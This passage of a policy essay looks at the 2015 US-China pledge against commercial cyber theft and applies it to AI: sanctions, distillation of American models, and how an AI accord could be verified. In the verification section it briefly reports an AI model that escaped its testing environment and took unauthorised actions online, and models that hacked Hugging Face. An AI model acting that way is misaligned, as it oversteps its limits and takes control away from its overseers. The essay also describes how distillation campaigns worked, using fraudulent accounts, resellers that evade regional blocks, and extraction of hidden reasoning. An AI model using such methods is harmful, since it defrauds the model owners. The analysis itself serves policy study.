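| 17 January 2025 | Yin Kecheng | A break-in at the Treasury itself | Unauthorised access |
| March 2025 | Zhou Shuai and his company | Selling stolen data | Unauthorised access |

The legal notices state the grounds for the sanctions more exactly than the press releases do. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, cites the order's clause on critical infrastructure for the APT31 sanctions (OFAC, 2024) and unauthorised access to computers for the sanctions on Zhou (OFAC, 2025). Both grounds, like most of the charges in the 2014 indictment, are easier to establish than theft for commercial advantage.

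Some of the victims did have valuable secrets. APT31's victims included aerospace and defence contractors and a Texas energy company, according to The Washington Times (2024). The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker* includes technology companies among the victims of Zhou and Yin. But in 2020 Zhou seemed to be working from a list of requests for telecoms data, border-crossing records and details of public servants, journalists and researchers on religion. This information would be useful to an intelligence service but of little use to a manufacturer.

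The choice of targets probably mattered more than the legal ground. Most of the sanctioned companies sold cybersecurity or hacking services, and none was a manufacturer accused of using a stolen design. The Washington Times called the March 2024 sanctions largely symbolic, since the targets probably had no American assets to freeze. The August 2015 threat, by contrast, was aimed at companies that did business in the United States. Adam Segal and Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations urged Washington in late 2018 to target such companies, and noted in *A New Old Threat* that the 2015 order already allowed it.

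### The tariffs of 2018

Trump punished China over technology mainly through trade. By December 2018 his tariffs covered $250 billion of Chinese imports, and Mnuchin told an interviewer that they were "about protecting U.S. technology". Washington had also restricted Chinese investment and blocked Chinese telecoms companies. By then, U.S. complaints ranged from surveillance of Chinese citizens to a military build-up in the Pacific, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported.

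Segal and Laskai suggest that Chinese policymakers may have concluded that they had little left to gain from the agreement. In 2015 China could avoid one specific penalty by making one specific promise, but in 2018 it would have had to change how it ran its industries, not just restrain some hackers, to get the tariffs removed. Restraint still had some value, because the Trump administration had made an end to state hacking of companies a condition of easing the trade war.

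Two Americans who knew the agreement well disagreed about how the trade war would affect it. James Lewis, a cyber policy specialist, told Mitchell in July 2018 that the deal might collapse. Painter expected China to keep its pledge even if the trade conflict got worse, partly because China had made similar promises to other countries.

The tariffs came too late to have started the resurgence. American participants in semi-official talks complained of backsliding in November 2017, months before the first tariffs took effect. Beijing may have expected the tariffs, since Washington had opened the trade investigation that August. But they don't easily explain the hacking of companies outside the United States. APT10 broke into companies in at least twelve countries, and Segal and Laskai name Canada and Germany among the victims of Chinese commercial hacking, though neither had joined Trump's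 trade war.

The evidence better supports a broader version of the argument, that China treated restraint as a favour to particular governments. Segal and Laskai note that as Chinese attacks fell in the United States in 2015, they increased in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia. China could withdraw such a favour when relations soured.

### What stolen technology was worth

The agreement may have broken down because China came to need foreign technology more. Its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for catching up in fields such as aerospace and robotics. American export controls later prevented Chinese companies from buying some of the technology they needed, such as chip-making tools, which gave them more reason to want stolen designs.

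Beijing published its Made in China 2025 industrial plan in May 2015, four months before the pledge, so the plan alone cannot explain why hacking first fell and then grew. The broad American controls on advanced chips date from October 2022, too late to explain the resurgence of 2017. They might explain why hackers targeted Taiwanese chip companies in 2025, though FireEye had already seen three Chinese groups inside semiconductor firms in the spring of 2016. Nobody has published a count of intrusions by industry before and after each new control. Such a count could settle how much the controls mattered.

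A 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing will not give up cyber espionage under any threat, because it "enables technological self-sufficiency" and the stakes are too high. That seems too strong, since China also badly wanted to catch up technologically in 2014, and the intrusions FireEye could see still fell by more than 90 percent in two years. Some of the work moved to better-hidden hackers, but the PLA, at least, cut back while the national goal stayed the same.

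### Two presidents and one summit

The agreement apparently weakened in 2017, as it might if it were a personal bargain between Xi and Obama. Xi had made the pledge to save a state visit, and Obama left office sixteen months later. But Xi was still in power, and the Trump administration got Chinese officials to reaffirm the pledge in October 2017. Americans complained of backsliding a month later, so the renewal achieved little.

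If the bargain was tied to summits, hacking should also have dropped before each later meeting of the presidents, as it did in the summer of 2015. No monthly count has appeared since FireEye's, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check. The ministerial dialogue lapsed after 2017, which probably made the problem worse because no Chinese minister then had to face questions about hacking between summits.

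### A lull to reorganise

Segal and Laskai's other explanation is that Beijing "always intended to continue commercial espionage" and only wanted to stop getting caught. On this account, which resembles Peter Mattis's 2015 worst-case scenario, hacking would dip while the PLA handed the work to the MSS. The PLA could then concentrate on preparing for war, and Xi could gain a diplomatic reward for changes he was making anyway.

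Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The decline began before the pledge. APT10, which worked with the MSS, allegedly kept hacking from about 2014 into 2018, and the later indictments mostly concern the MSS and its contractors. If the MSS was behind the Trimble theft in December 2015, this is also the only explanation that accounts for it, because Obama was still in office, there were no tariffs, and Carlin had just repeated the threat of sanctions.

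However, the same events could have followed if Xi had been sincere but failed to restrain the MSS. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, was also inferring intent from conduct when he said in December 2018 that China "may not intend to live up to its promises" (South China Morning Post).

Reorganisation therefore explains why some theft continued throughout better than it explains the increase officials noticed at the end of 2017. By then Obama had left office, the trade investigation was under way, and two years had passed without sanctions. All three could have encouraged the hackers, and the public dates are too close together to separate their effects. Washington could have tested the effect of penalties by sanctioning a large Chinese company that had used hacked files and watching what the hackers did, but there is no public record that it tried.

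### Accusations with allies

Britain and other allies joined the United States in blaming China for the APT10 hacking in December 2018. Segal and Laskai had recommended this approach, citing the seven countries that had jointly blamed Russia that February for the destructive NotPetya malware. They argued that a coalition would show China defying "an increasingly accepted international norm". Allied support made the complaint harder to dismiss as a move in Trump's trade war.

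The allies had become used to accusing China together, but increasingly over matters other than theft for companies, which the pledge covered. In March 2024 the United States and Britain both sanctioned people linked to APT31, according to SiliconANGLE's *US and UK announce sanctions against alleged Chinese cyber espionage group* (2024), and the United States based its sanctions on the threat to infrastructure. In an April 2026 advisory, agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and elsewhere warned that Chinese hackers were hiding behind large networks of hijacked household devices.

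Beijing seems to dislike public accusations of hacking. Segal (2022) says in *Adam Segal Testimony* that China and Russia used the 2015 UN talks to voice concern about the United States' growing willingness to name state-backed hackers.

### The December 2025 pause

On 3 December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction the MSS over Salt Typhoon, the campaign against American phone companies, to avoid upsetting a trade truce. Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) gives the terms of the 30 October truce. Washington would not impose 100 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, and Beijing would hold off on export licensing for rare earth minerals and magnets. The administration would also avoid major new export controls. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi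 Summit Revealed* later treated the pause as fact.

The pause weakened the threat of sanctions behind the pledge, even though Salt Typhoon was national-security espionage and so did not breach it. The MSS, which is linked to most of the commercial hacking charged since 2017, had now seen a trade deal shield it from sanctions, as one had apparently shielded APT10's backers in 2018. China had more to lose from a quarrel over hacking before the 2015 summit. Ten years later, Beijing could threaten American supplies of rare earths, and Washington backed off.

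Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) reported that the administration had not publicly responded to any of the past year's Chinese attacks on government agencies. This is a slight overstatement, because in March 2025 the Justice Department had unsealed charges against Yin, whom the Treasury had already linked to the break-in at the Treasury itself.

### "What they do, we do too"

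On 15 May 2026, flying home from a summit in Beijing, Trump told reporters that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, who had responded by talking about American attacks on China. Trump said "what they do, we do too", according to Defense One's *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026). He added, "We spy like hell on them too" (Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026)). He had said much the same in April about a Chinese intrusion that the FBI had called a "major incident", according to Raw Story's *Trump shrugs off cyber attack from foreign adversary*.

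CSIS considered Trump's May remark a notable concession for a sitting president. James Clapper had been as frank about spying between governments in 2015, when he discussed the stolen personnel records. But Clapper distinguished such spying from theft for companies, whereas Trump grouped attacks and spying together and made no exception for trade secrets. He probably did not mean that American agencies steal for American firms, but the American case against China had always depended on the claim that the two countries behave differently. Chinese officials can now quote an American president to dispute that claim.

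### A new law on trade-secret theft

Congress had meanwhile passed the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, which covers foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The president must identify them and impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on any that are organisations, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo by the think tank IAPS. The thief need not be a hacker or work for a government, so the law covers much that the pledge leaves out. It was also meant to give the president less choice than the 2015 order, which permits sanctions but does not require them.

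The government still took three years to use it. The first target, in February 2026, was a Russian broker called Operation Zero. The US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says the broker had bought eight secret hacking tools from an employee of an American defence contractor.

The State Department then sanctioned five Chinese entities on 19 October 2026 over the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury had convicted him in January of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI systems. The five were a company he had founded in Shanghai, the investment firm MiraclePlus, which had given it seed money, and three related partnerships (IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026)). Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, but the sanctions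 do not freeze their assets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Beijing said it strongly opposed the sanctions.

Washington had thus penalised Chinese companies that received stolen technology, as it had threatened in August 2015. But Ding was an employee who copied files from his employer's network, and the sanctions were not based on hacking by the Chinese state, so the case fell outside the pledge. It was also easier to prove than most hacking cases. Ding was in the United States, where the FBI could arrest him, and he had told potential investors in China that he could copy and adapt Google's technology.

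## Would a pledge like this cover the copying of AI models?

A pledge worded like the 2015 one would cover a Chinese spy agency hacking into an American AI company and copying a model for a Chinese company to use. It probably would not cover distillation, the kind of copying that the US government complained about in 2026. Chinese companies allegedly trained their own models on the answers of American ones, which they got by opening accounts under false pretences rather than by breaking into a network.

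### Two ways to copy a model

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, a huge collection of numbers that determine how it responds. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers can only send questions and read the answers. A hacker who copies the weights from those servers can run the model elsewhere, retrain it or strip out its safeguards, and the owner has no way to retrieve the copy.

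Distillation copies a model's behavior without taking its weights. A developer sends another company's model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The imitation may be good at some tasks and poor at others, and the developer still needs chips, engineers and a reasonable model to start from. Fedasiuk (2026) points out in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that every AI lab uses distillation, and that American labs use it on their own models. The American complaint is about adversarial distillation, which means distilling a model at scale against its owner's terms.

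### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of them. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, commercial resellers supplied the accounts, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 at once, mixing the companies' questions with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy human customer could also reach, so a typical account might not have looked unusual on its own.

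OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its model Gemini, according to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026). All these figures came from the alleged victims, which compete with the companies they accused.

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the director of its science office, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum promised that the government would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments, and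 sent Beijing a formal message. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable, a newer Anthropic model, to build Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft".

The most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September 2026. It names six developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these developers extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The developers allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get round the American companies' regional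 restrictions, and switched automatically to another route when a company blocked one. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. According to the advisory, MiniMax also tried to make Anthropic's coding tool operate as if it were a MiniMax product.

Some entries in the advisory's lists of copied models do not fit the charge. The advisory says DeepSeek used GPT-5 to help train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it can only have helped with later versions of V3. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download and use. These entries look like careless drafting, and the main allegation still agrees with what the companies had reported.

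China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the claims were groundless, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry said distillation "is a common practice" that American companies also use, and that Washington wanted a monopoly. It said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States suppressed Chinese AI companies on this pretext.

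The ministry was right that distillation is common, and the agencies' advisory calls it legitimate and useful. But the agencies had accused the developers of using disguised accounts to get past restrictions, and the ministry's statement, as AP quotes it, does not address that accusation. The reply also goes further than China's denials about hacking. In 2020 a Chinese spokesman denied that China stole trade secrets but did not defend such theft, whereas the commerce ministry now defends distillation as normal. A promise to stop it would therefore require Beijing to concede more in principle than the 2015 pledge did.

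Congress has been working on the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the Commerce Department investigate which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" and publish their names. A committee of officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. The president could also choose to freeze their American property.

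The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In June a Michigan congressman offered its text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026)). The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, while the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026)). The Act was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. A separate bill would have the government write guidance on countering distillation and bring companies together to discuss cyber defence, as Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October.

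### How the two acts fare under the 2015 tests

| Condition in the 2015 pledge | A state agency hacks in and copies the weights | A company distils a model through false accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The state did it or knowingly supported it | Yes | Unproven |
| It was theft by cyber means | Yes | It was online, but may be fraud or breach of contract instead of theft |
| The thief took intellectual property or confidential business information | Yes | Doubtful for ordinary answers, more likely for hidden reasoning |
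| The purpose was to give companies an advantage | Only if a company was meant to get the model | Usually yes |

Model weights are ordinary trade secrets, because their owner spends heavily to produce them and keeps them hidden. Copying them from a company's server is also the kind of hacking the two presidents had in mind. It is less clear whether the purpose of the theft would fall under the pledge, because a leading model is useful to both a software company and an air force. If the MSS stole one for military use, the pledge would allow it, and so would the rule that American agencies apply to themselves. The pledge would also not cover an employee who carried the weights out, just as it did not cover Linwei Ding's theft of Google's AI secrets.

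Distillation is harder to call theft. The developers seem to have paid for at least some of their access, and the owner still has its model. The owner's terms may forbid customers to train a rival model on the answers, but breaking a contract is not usually stealing. The false accounts strengthen the accusation. Just Security suggests that the American law against unauthorised computer access may fit better than trade-secret law, because the developers used fraudulent credentials to get past restrictions. Distillation might then be a crime in the United States without being the "cyber-enabled theft" that the pledge forbids.

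It is also unclear whether the developers took anything the pledge protects. A company that sells answers to the public can hardly call each one confidential, and whether systematically extracted answers are trade secrets is a novel question, according to Just Security. American trade-secret law lets a competitor buy a product and take it apart, and a Chinese developer could describe distillation in roughly those terms. But the law does not let anyone obtain a secret by misrepresentation, and Anthropic could describe the false accounts that way.

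The American case is strongest for hidden reasoning. Many models work through a problem step by step before they answer, and their owners often hide those steps from paying customers so that rivals cannot learn from them. This makes the steps much closer to a trade secret than an ordinary answer is. The September advisory lists extracting this reasoning among the developers' more advanced tactics.

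Beijing can also question the American companies' right to the material, since they trained their own models on text from the internet, often without asking the people who wrote it. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, notes that questions about who owns the data in AI systems are fraught. These ownership questions make "intellectual property" a poor term to base an AI accord on, though they do not excuse the false accounts.

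Even if distillation is theft of protected property, the 2015 wording covers it only if the Chinese government took part or knowingly supported it. The three agencies allege only that the government's "awareness" is likely. A government can be aware of something without supporting it, and the 2015 text does not define support. Since the State Department's message in April, Beijing can no longer claim that it has not been told, but being told does not amount to support. The Model Theft Act sets a better test, because it would require the Commerce Department to identify any foreign government agencies that gave the developers "material assistance". Proof that a ministry had paid for the accounts, or chosen which skills to copy, would be much stronger evidence of support than awareness is.

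Purpose is the hardest of the pledge's conditions to prove in hacking cases but the easiest in distillation, because the company that collects the answers also trains the new model and profits from it. But some of the developers publish their models' weights, so American companies can benefit from the copying too. American officials also present distillation as a threat to national security, partly because copied abilities may reach the Chinese military. Research cited by Just Security found dozens of PLA contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The more Washington stresses military use, the more easily Beijing can claim that the copying is security work, which the pledge allows.

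### Would the method of 2015 work again?

A Just Security article proposes an approach close to Washington's in 2015, when it threatened the companies that profited and left room for a deal. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. A new executive order would then stop American cloud companies from renting them computers for training AI, and would allow sanctions on the engineers and account resellers involved. If the copying continued, the president would freeze the developers' American property. At each stage, the developers could win relief by making verifiable commitments to stop and dismantling the false accounts. The April 2015 sanctions order might already cover distillation, since it deals with theft for commercial advantage, but the article recommends a new order that allows milder penalties as intermediate steps.

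The threat of sanctions would affect the six companies in the advisory very differently. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, so sanctions could hurt it badly and would likely provoke Beijing for the same reason. DeepSeek has less American business to lose, apart from its access to chips. Just Security expects China's most serious reply to be restricting exports of critical minerals.

That risk has already made Washington hesitate. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of officials from several departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List in June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Holding back can create leverage, as it did before Xi's visit in 2015, but it creates much less if Beijing concludes that trade worries will always stop the sanctions.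 The December 2025 pause over Salt Typhoon had already suggested that they would.

Accounts also differ on how much stopping distillation would achieve. The September advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' AI development. Fedasiuk thinks it explains less of their progress than many people in Washington would like to believe. By his account, DeepSeek made R1 cheap to train mainly by changing its reinforcement learning, a method in which a model improves by trial and error, and Moonshot developed its own technique for running swarms of AI agents. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

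Both could be partly right, since a developer can invent a good training method and feed it copied data. Finding out would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the Chinese developers could do. Just Security supports the Act partly because its investigations might show how much each developer relied on distillation, and accepts that the public record does not show this yet. For now, Fedasiuk's argument seems stronger. The advisory shows that the copying was extensive, but lists of copied models cannot show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it.

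Uren argues that the White House's plan will not work. He likens its information sharing, best practices and diplomatic protest to the ineffective measures Washington used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He would rather tighten chip export controls, and notes that DeepSeek's V4 model came out late because the company had tried and failed to train it on Huawei's chips.

His criticism of the April memorandum is fair, but the history he cites includes one partial success. In 2015 Washington threatened particular companies with sanctions and got a promise from Beijing, and visible hacking stayed low for some time afterwards. The memorandum contained no such specific threat. Bessent's warning in July was closer to the 2015 threat, but it is of little use until the developers believe it.

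Some evidence from China supports his case for chip controls. By November 2026 the American government and American AI companies were restricting both chips and access to models, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described Chinese developers as suddenly in serious trouble. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. That estimate concerns chips, and there is no comparable one for losing access to Claude or GPT.

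### What a clause would have to define

An accord would need separate rules for copying a model's weights and for attacking a model through queries. The two are easily confused, as the Model Theft Act shows. Its opening section lists weights among the things that attackers obtain, but its definition of an attack covers only "querying", or sending a model questions. That definition would arguably exclude a hacker who copied the weights straight from a server.

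The definition's treatment of distillation is also a problem, because it relies partly on companies' terms of service. Querying a model to build or improve another one counts as an attack if it bypasses access controls, uses fraudulent credentials, or breaks terms that forbid training on the answers. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, describes the objection that terms of service are private contracts, which vary between companies and can change often. If an international accord used this definition, an American company could expand China's obligations by changing its own terms.

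The article suggests requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. This seems a better basis for an agreement, because Beijing could accept it without conceding that distillation, a common technique, is wrong. It is also close to Fedasiuk's view that Washington should punish the fraud and leave distillation alone. The two governments would still have to decide what "systematic" means. Google complained about 100,000 queries and Anthropic about 16 million exchanges. Researchers who test models for safety may also need to send questions in bulk.

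The clause should also list what it protects, such as weights and hidden reasoning, so that nobody has to settle first whether a model's answer is intellectual property. It would have to protect both countries' companies. The Act covers only models with American owners, which is normal for an American law but would not work as a mutual promise.

A ban on theft that a government commits or knowingly supports would do little to stop copying by private developers. A more useful pledge would require each government to act against a seller of false accounts on its territory within a fixed time after the other government identifies the seller. The 2015 agreement contained a looser promise to help with investigations, and China gave no meaningful response when Washington asked about Boyusec. The Act already defines such sellers, and it exempts services that only help people in places like China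 reach the internet and express themselves freely. Beijing restricts those services, so it might well refuse the exemption or use its new duty as a reason to close more of them.

The hardest choice in a pledge covering model weights is whether to ban only theft meant to help companies, as the 2015 agreement did. Under that limit, either government could take the other's best model and say that its armed forces needed it. A ban on stealing weights for any purpose would also bind the NSA, and Washington has never accepted such a limit on its spying. The United States might lose little at first, since it can download the Chinese models whose weights are public.

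## Could an AI accord be checked in the same way?

The 2015 method would work for some promises about AI but not others. American companies judged the 2015 pledge by looking for Chinese hackers on their own networks. They could look for theft of an AI model or sabotage of a power grid in the same way. They could not detect a Chinese lab training a forbidden model, because the lab would use its own computers and leave no trace in the United States. To verify a promise about what each country does with its own AI, each would need checks inside the other's data centres, and engineers still have to build much of the equipment for that.

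### What the two governments have said so far

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first commitment when they met in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. "We talked about possibly working together for guardrails," Trump told reporters afterwards, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two sides also agreed to hold government-level talks on AI, according to the news magazine The Wire China. The technology news site TNW noted at the time that no signed text had appeared, though some websites have since described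 a signed safety pact.

The talks began in September, after Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Another exchange in the dialogue is due in November.

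The White House announced the same dialogue and, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese list uses "AI". The difference is trivial, but in 2015 the two governments negotiated their published wording almost word for word.

Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, suggests that the incident channel might only mean that Bessent and the vice premier will pick up their phones in a crisis, and he cites a WIRED report that China had been "noncommittal". The Chinese list resolves the doubt about whether China agreed, since it records China's agreement to set up the channel. But the channel could still be as limited as Prescott suggests, because the list does not name the officials who would answer or define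 an incident.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he described a narrower promise that covered only a "major military operation" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

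China's account of the meeting includes neither promise. In the report by the state news agency Xinhua, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and wants AI to remain "under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described but much vaguer. In 2015, China's own published list settled a similar doubt. The evidence for the specific promises at Shenzhen is what American officials told television interviewers, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military promise would work.

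### Five promises, and who would notice a breach

None of these statements gives either government a way to check on the other. How much that matters depends on what is promised. The table lists five promises that an accord might contain. Two of them, on incidents and weapons, build on what the governments have already discussed.

| Promise | Who would notice a breach | How soon | Would an accuser have to prove intent? | Could private firms supply evidence? |
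|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to steal AI models | The company that owns the model | Within days or months, or never | Only if the promise is limited to theft for companies | Yes |
| Not to attack infrastructure with AI | The operator of the grid, port or phone network | At once for sabotage, much later for a hidden foothold | No for sabotage, yes for a foothold | Yes |
| To report serious AI incidents | The developer, and foreigners only if the harm spreads | When the harm spreads, or never | No, but the accuser must show that the government knew | Sometimes |
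| To keep humans in control of weapons | The armed forces that broke the promise | Perhaps after a war, perhaps never | No | Rarely |
| To limit the training or use of AI | The developer and its data centre staff | When the model reaches the public, or never | No | Partly, from chip and cloud records |

When a model is stolen or a power grid is sabotaged, the victim in the other country has evidence that it can examine without anyone's permission. A secret training run has no such victim, so the difficulty is finding out that it happened. Proving intent was the hardest part of judging the 2015 pledge, but it matters much less for the promises at the bottom of the table, because a training run either exceeds an agreed limit or does not, whatever its purpose.

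Model theft is the closest to what security firms were already watching for in 2015. A leading model's weights are a very large file, which may help the owner notice someone copying them out, but a careful thief could still escape notice. If a Chinese company sold a service based on the stolen copy, the owner might recognise patterns in its answers, though a model distilled from the original can show the same patterns. The owner would probably never know if a ministry ran the copy in its own data centre.

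**Attacks on infrastructure** are easier to notice, at least when they succeed. A promise not to use AI in such attacks is harder to check than a promise not to carry them out at all, because an electricity company can find an intruder's commands without being able to tell whether a person or a model wrote them. Sometimes the company that runs the model can tell. Anthropic was able to describe the 2025 espionage campaign in detail because the hackers had used its own model. AI companies are thus a source of evidence that did not exist in 2015, but they can monitor only their own customers. Hackers who download a model and run it on their own machines leave no record with its developer. An accord would do better to ban the attacks regardless of the tools used.

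Hidden footholds like Volt Typhoon's would raise the argument about intent again, since an intruder in a port's network may be preparing sabotage or only collecting information. The governments could avoid that argument by banning any entry into the systems that control civilian power or water. Both militaries would probably object, because they want the option of using that access in a war.

Whether a promise to **report incidents** can be checked depends on where the harm occurs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, as Roytburg mentions. Hugging Face could see the attack on its own systems. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one escaped its testing environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet, according to Prescott. If that model had reached a Chinese bank, Beijing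 might have learned of it without notice from Washington. But Beijing would have had to rely on OpenAI to tell the American government, and on the American government to pass it on, if the model had misbehaved only inside the test environment.

The promise would also need a threshold for which incidents to report. Prescott cites an Axios report that AI companies were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had behaved unexpectedly, too many for a minister to phone Beijing about each one. But each government would decide which of its own incidents met the threshold before the other heard of any, and it would be tempted to judge leniently. Reporting an incident in a military project would be especially awkward because it would reveal the project. The governments could at least make test calls to check that someone answers the line.

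**Weapons** are much harder to monitor. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner may be able to change one into the other with a software update. Even the wreckage might not show which kind it was. Bessent's word "involved" is also weak, since an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds because the software recommends them is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons uses the stronger word "control", but a foreign government might learn of a breach only from a launch. China and the United States may well keep that promise anyway, since neither wants software to start a nuclear war.

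Limits on training are hard to confirm, as the September 2026 announcements by American AI companies show. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Chinese officials had no way to check what either company was running on its computers.

Limits on use are easier to check in some cases. If a developer publishes a model's weights or sells access to it, the other government can test the model as any customer could. A ban on releasing models that give useful help with biological weapons would be fairly simple to monitor, although publishing the test questions would be dangerous. The other government could not run such tests on a model that a company or an army keeps for its own use.

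### What outsiders can learn about a data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes two ways of checking an agreement. In unilateral verification, one government monitors the other without its help, for example with satellites or spies. In cooperative verification, the government being checked actively tries to prove that it is keeping its word. Washington monitored the 2015 pledge entirely by unilateral means.

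Harack and colleagues conclude that watching from outside is of limited use for checking rules about computing, because states cannot reliably obtain detailed knowledge of each other's computations. They also estimate what governments could verify now and after five years of serious effort.

| Kind of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
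| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These are the researchers' judgements rather than test results, though they tried to err on the side of caution. They assumed that developers could spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors could not watch only the biggest sites. They also assumed that better algorithms would quickly make the same number of chips more capable, and that spies and armies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. The optimistic "yes" for data centres depends on governments starting the work and paying for it. AI also changes a lot in five years, so the tools could arrive after the models that an accord was meant to prevent.

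Amodei proposed to the Security Council that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments. That order makes sense if verification takes years to develop. But the early agreements would rest largely on trust, because states close their weapons laboratories to foreigners, just as they do their data centres.

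Satellites and intelligence agencies are the most mature tools, and using them requires no new permission. Harack and colleagues think these tools can show in broad terms what a country is doing, such as how much it is investing in computing and power. A satellite can photograph a new data centre and the power lines leading to it, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

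A spy inside the developer's network might discover a secret training run. If the governments banned hacking into AI companies for any purpose, they would also ban some of this spying, which would make any rules on training runs harder to check. The 2015 pledge avoided this problem because it did not cover national-security espionage.

### Counting chips and inspecting buildings

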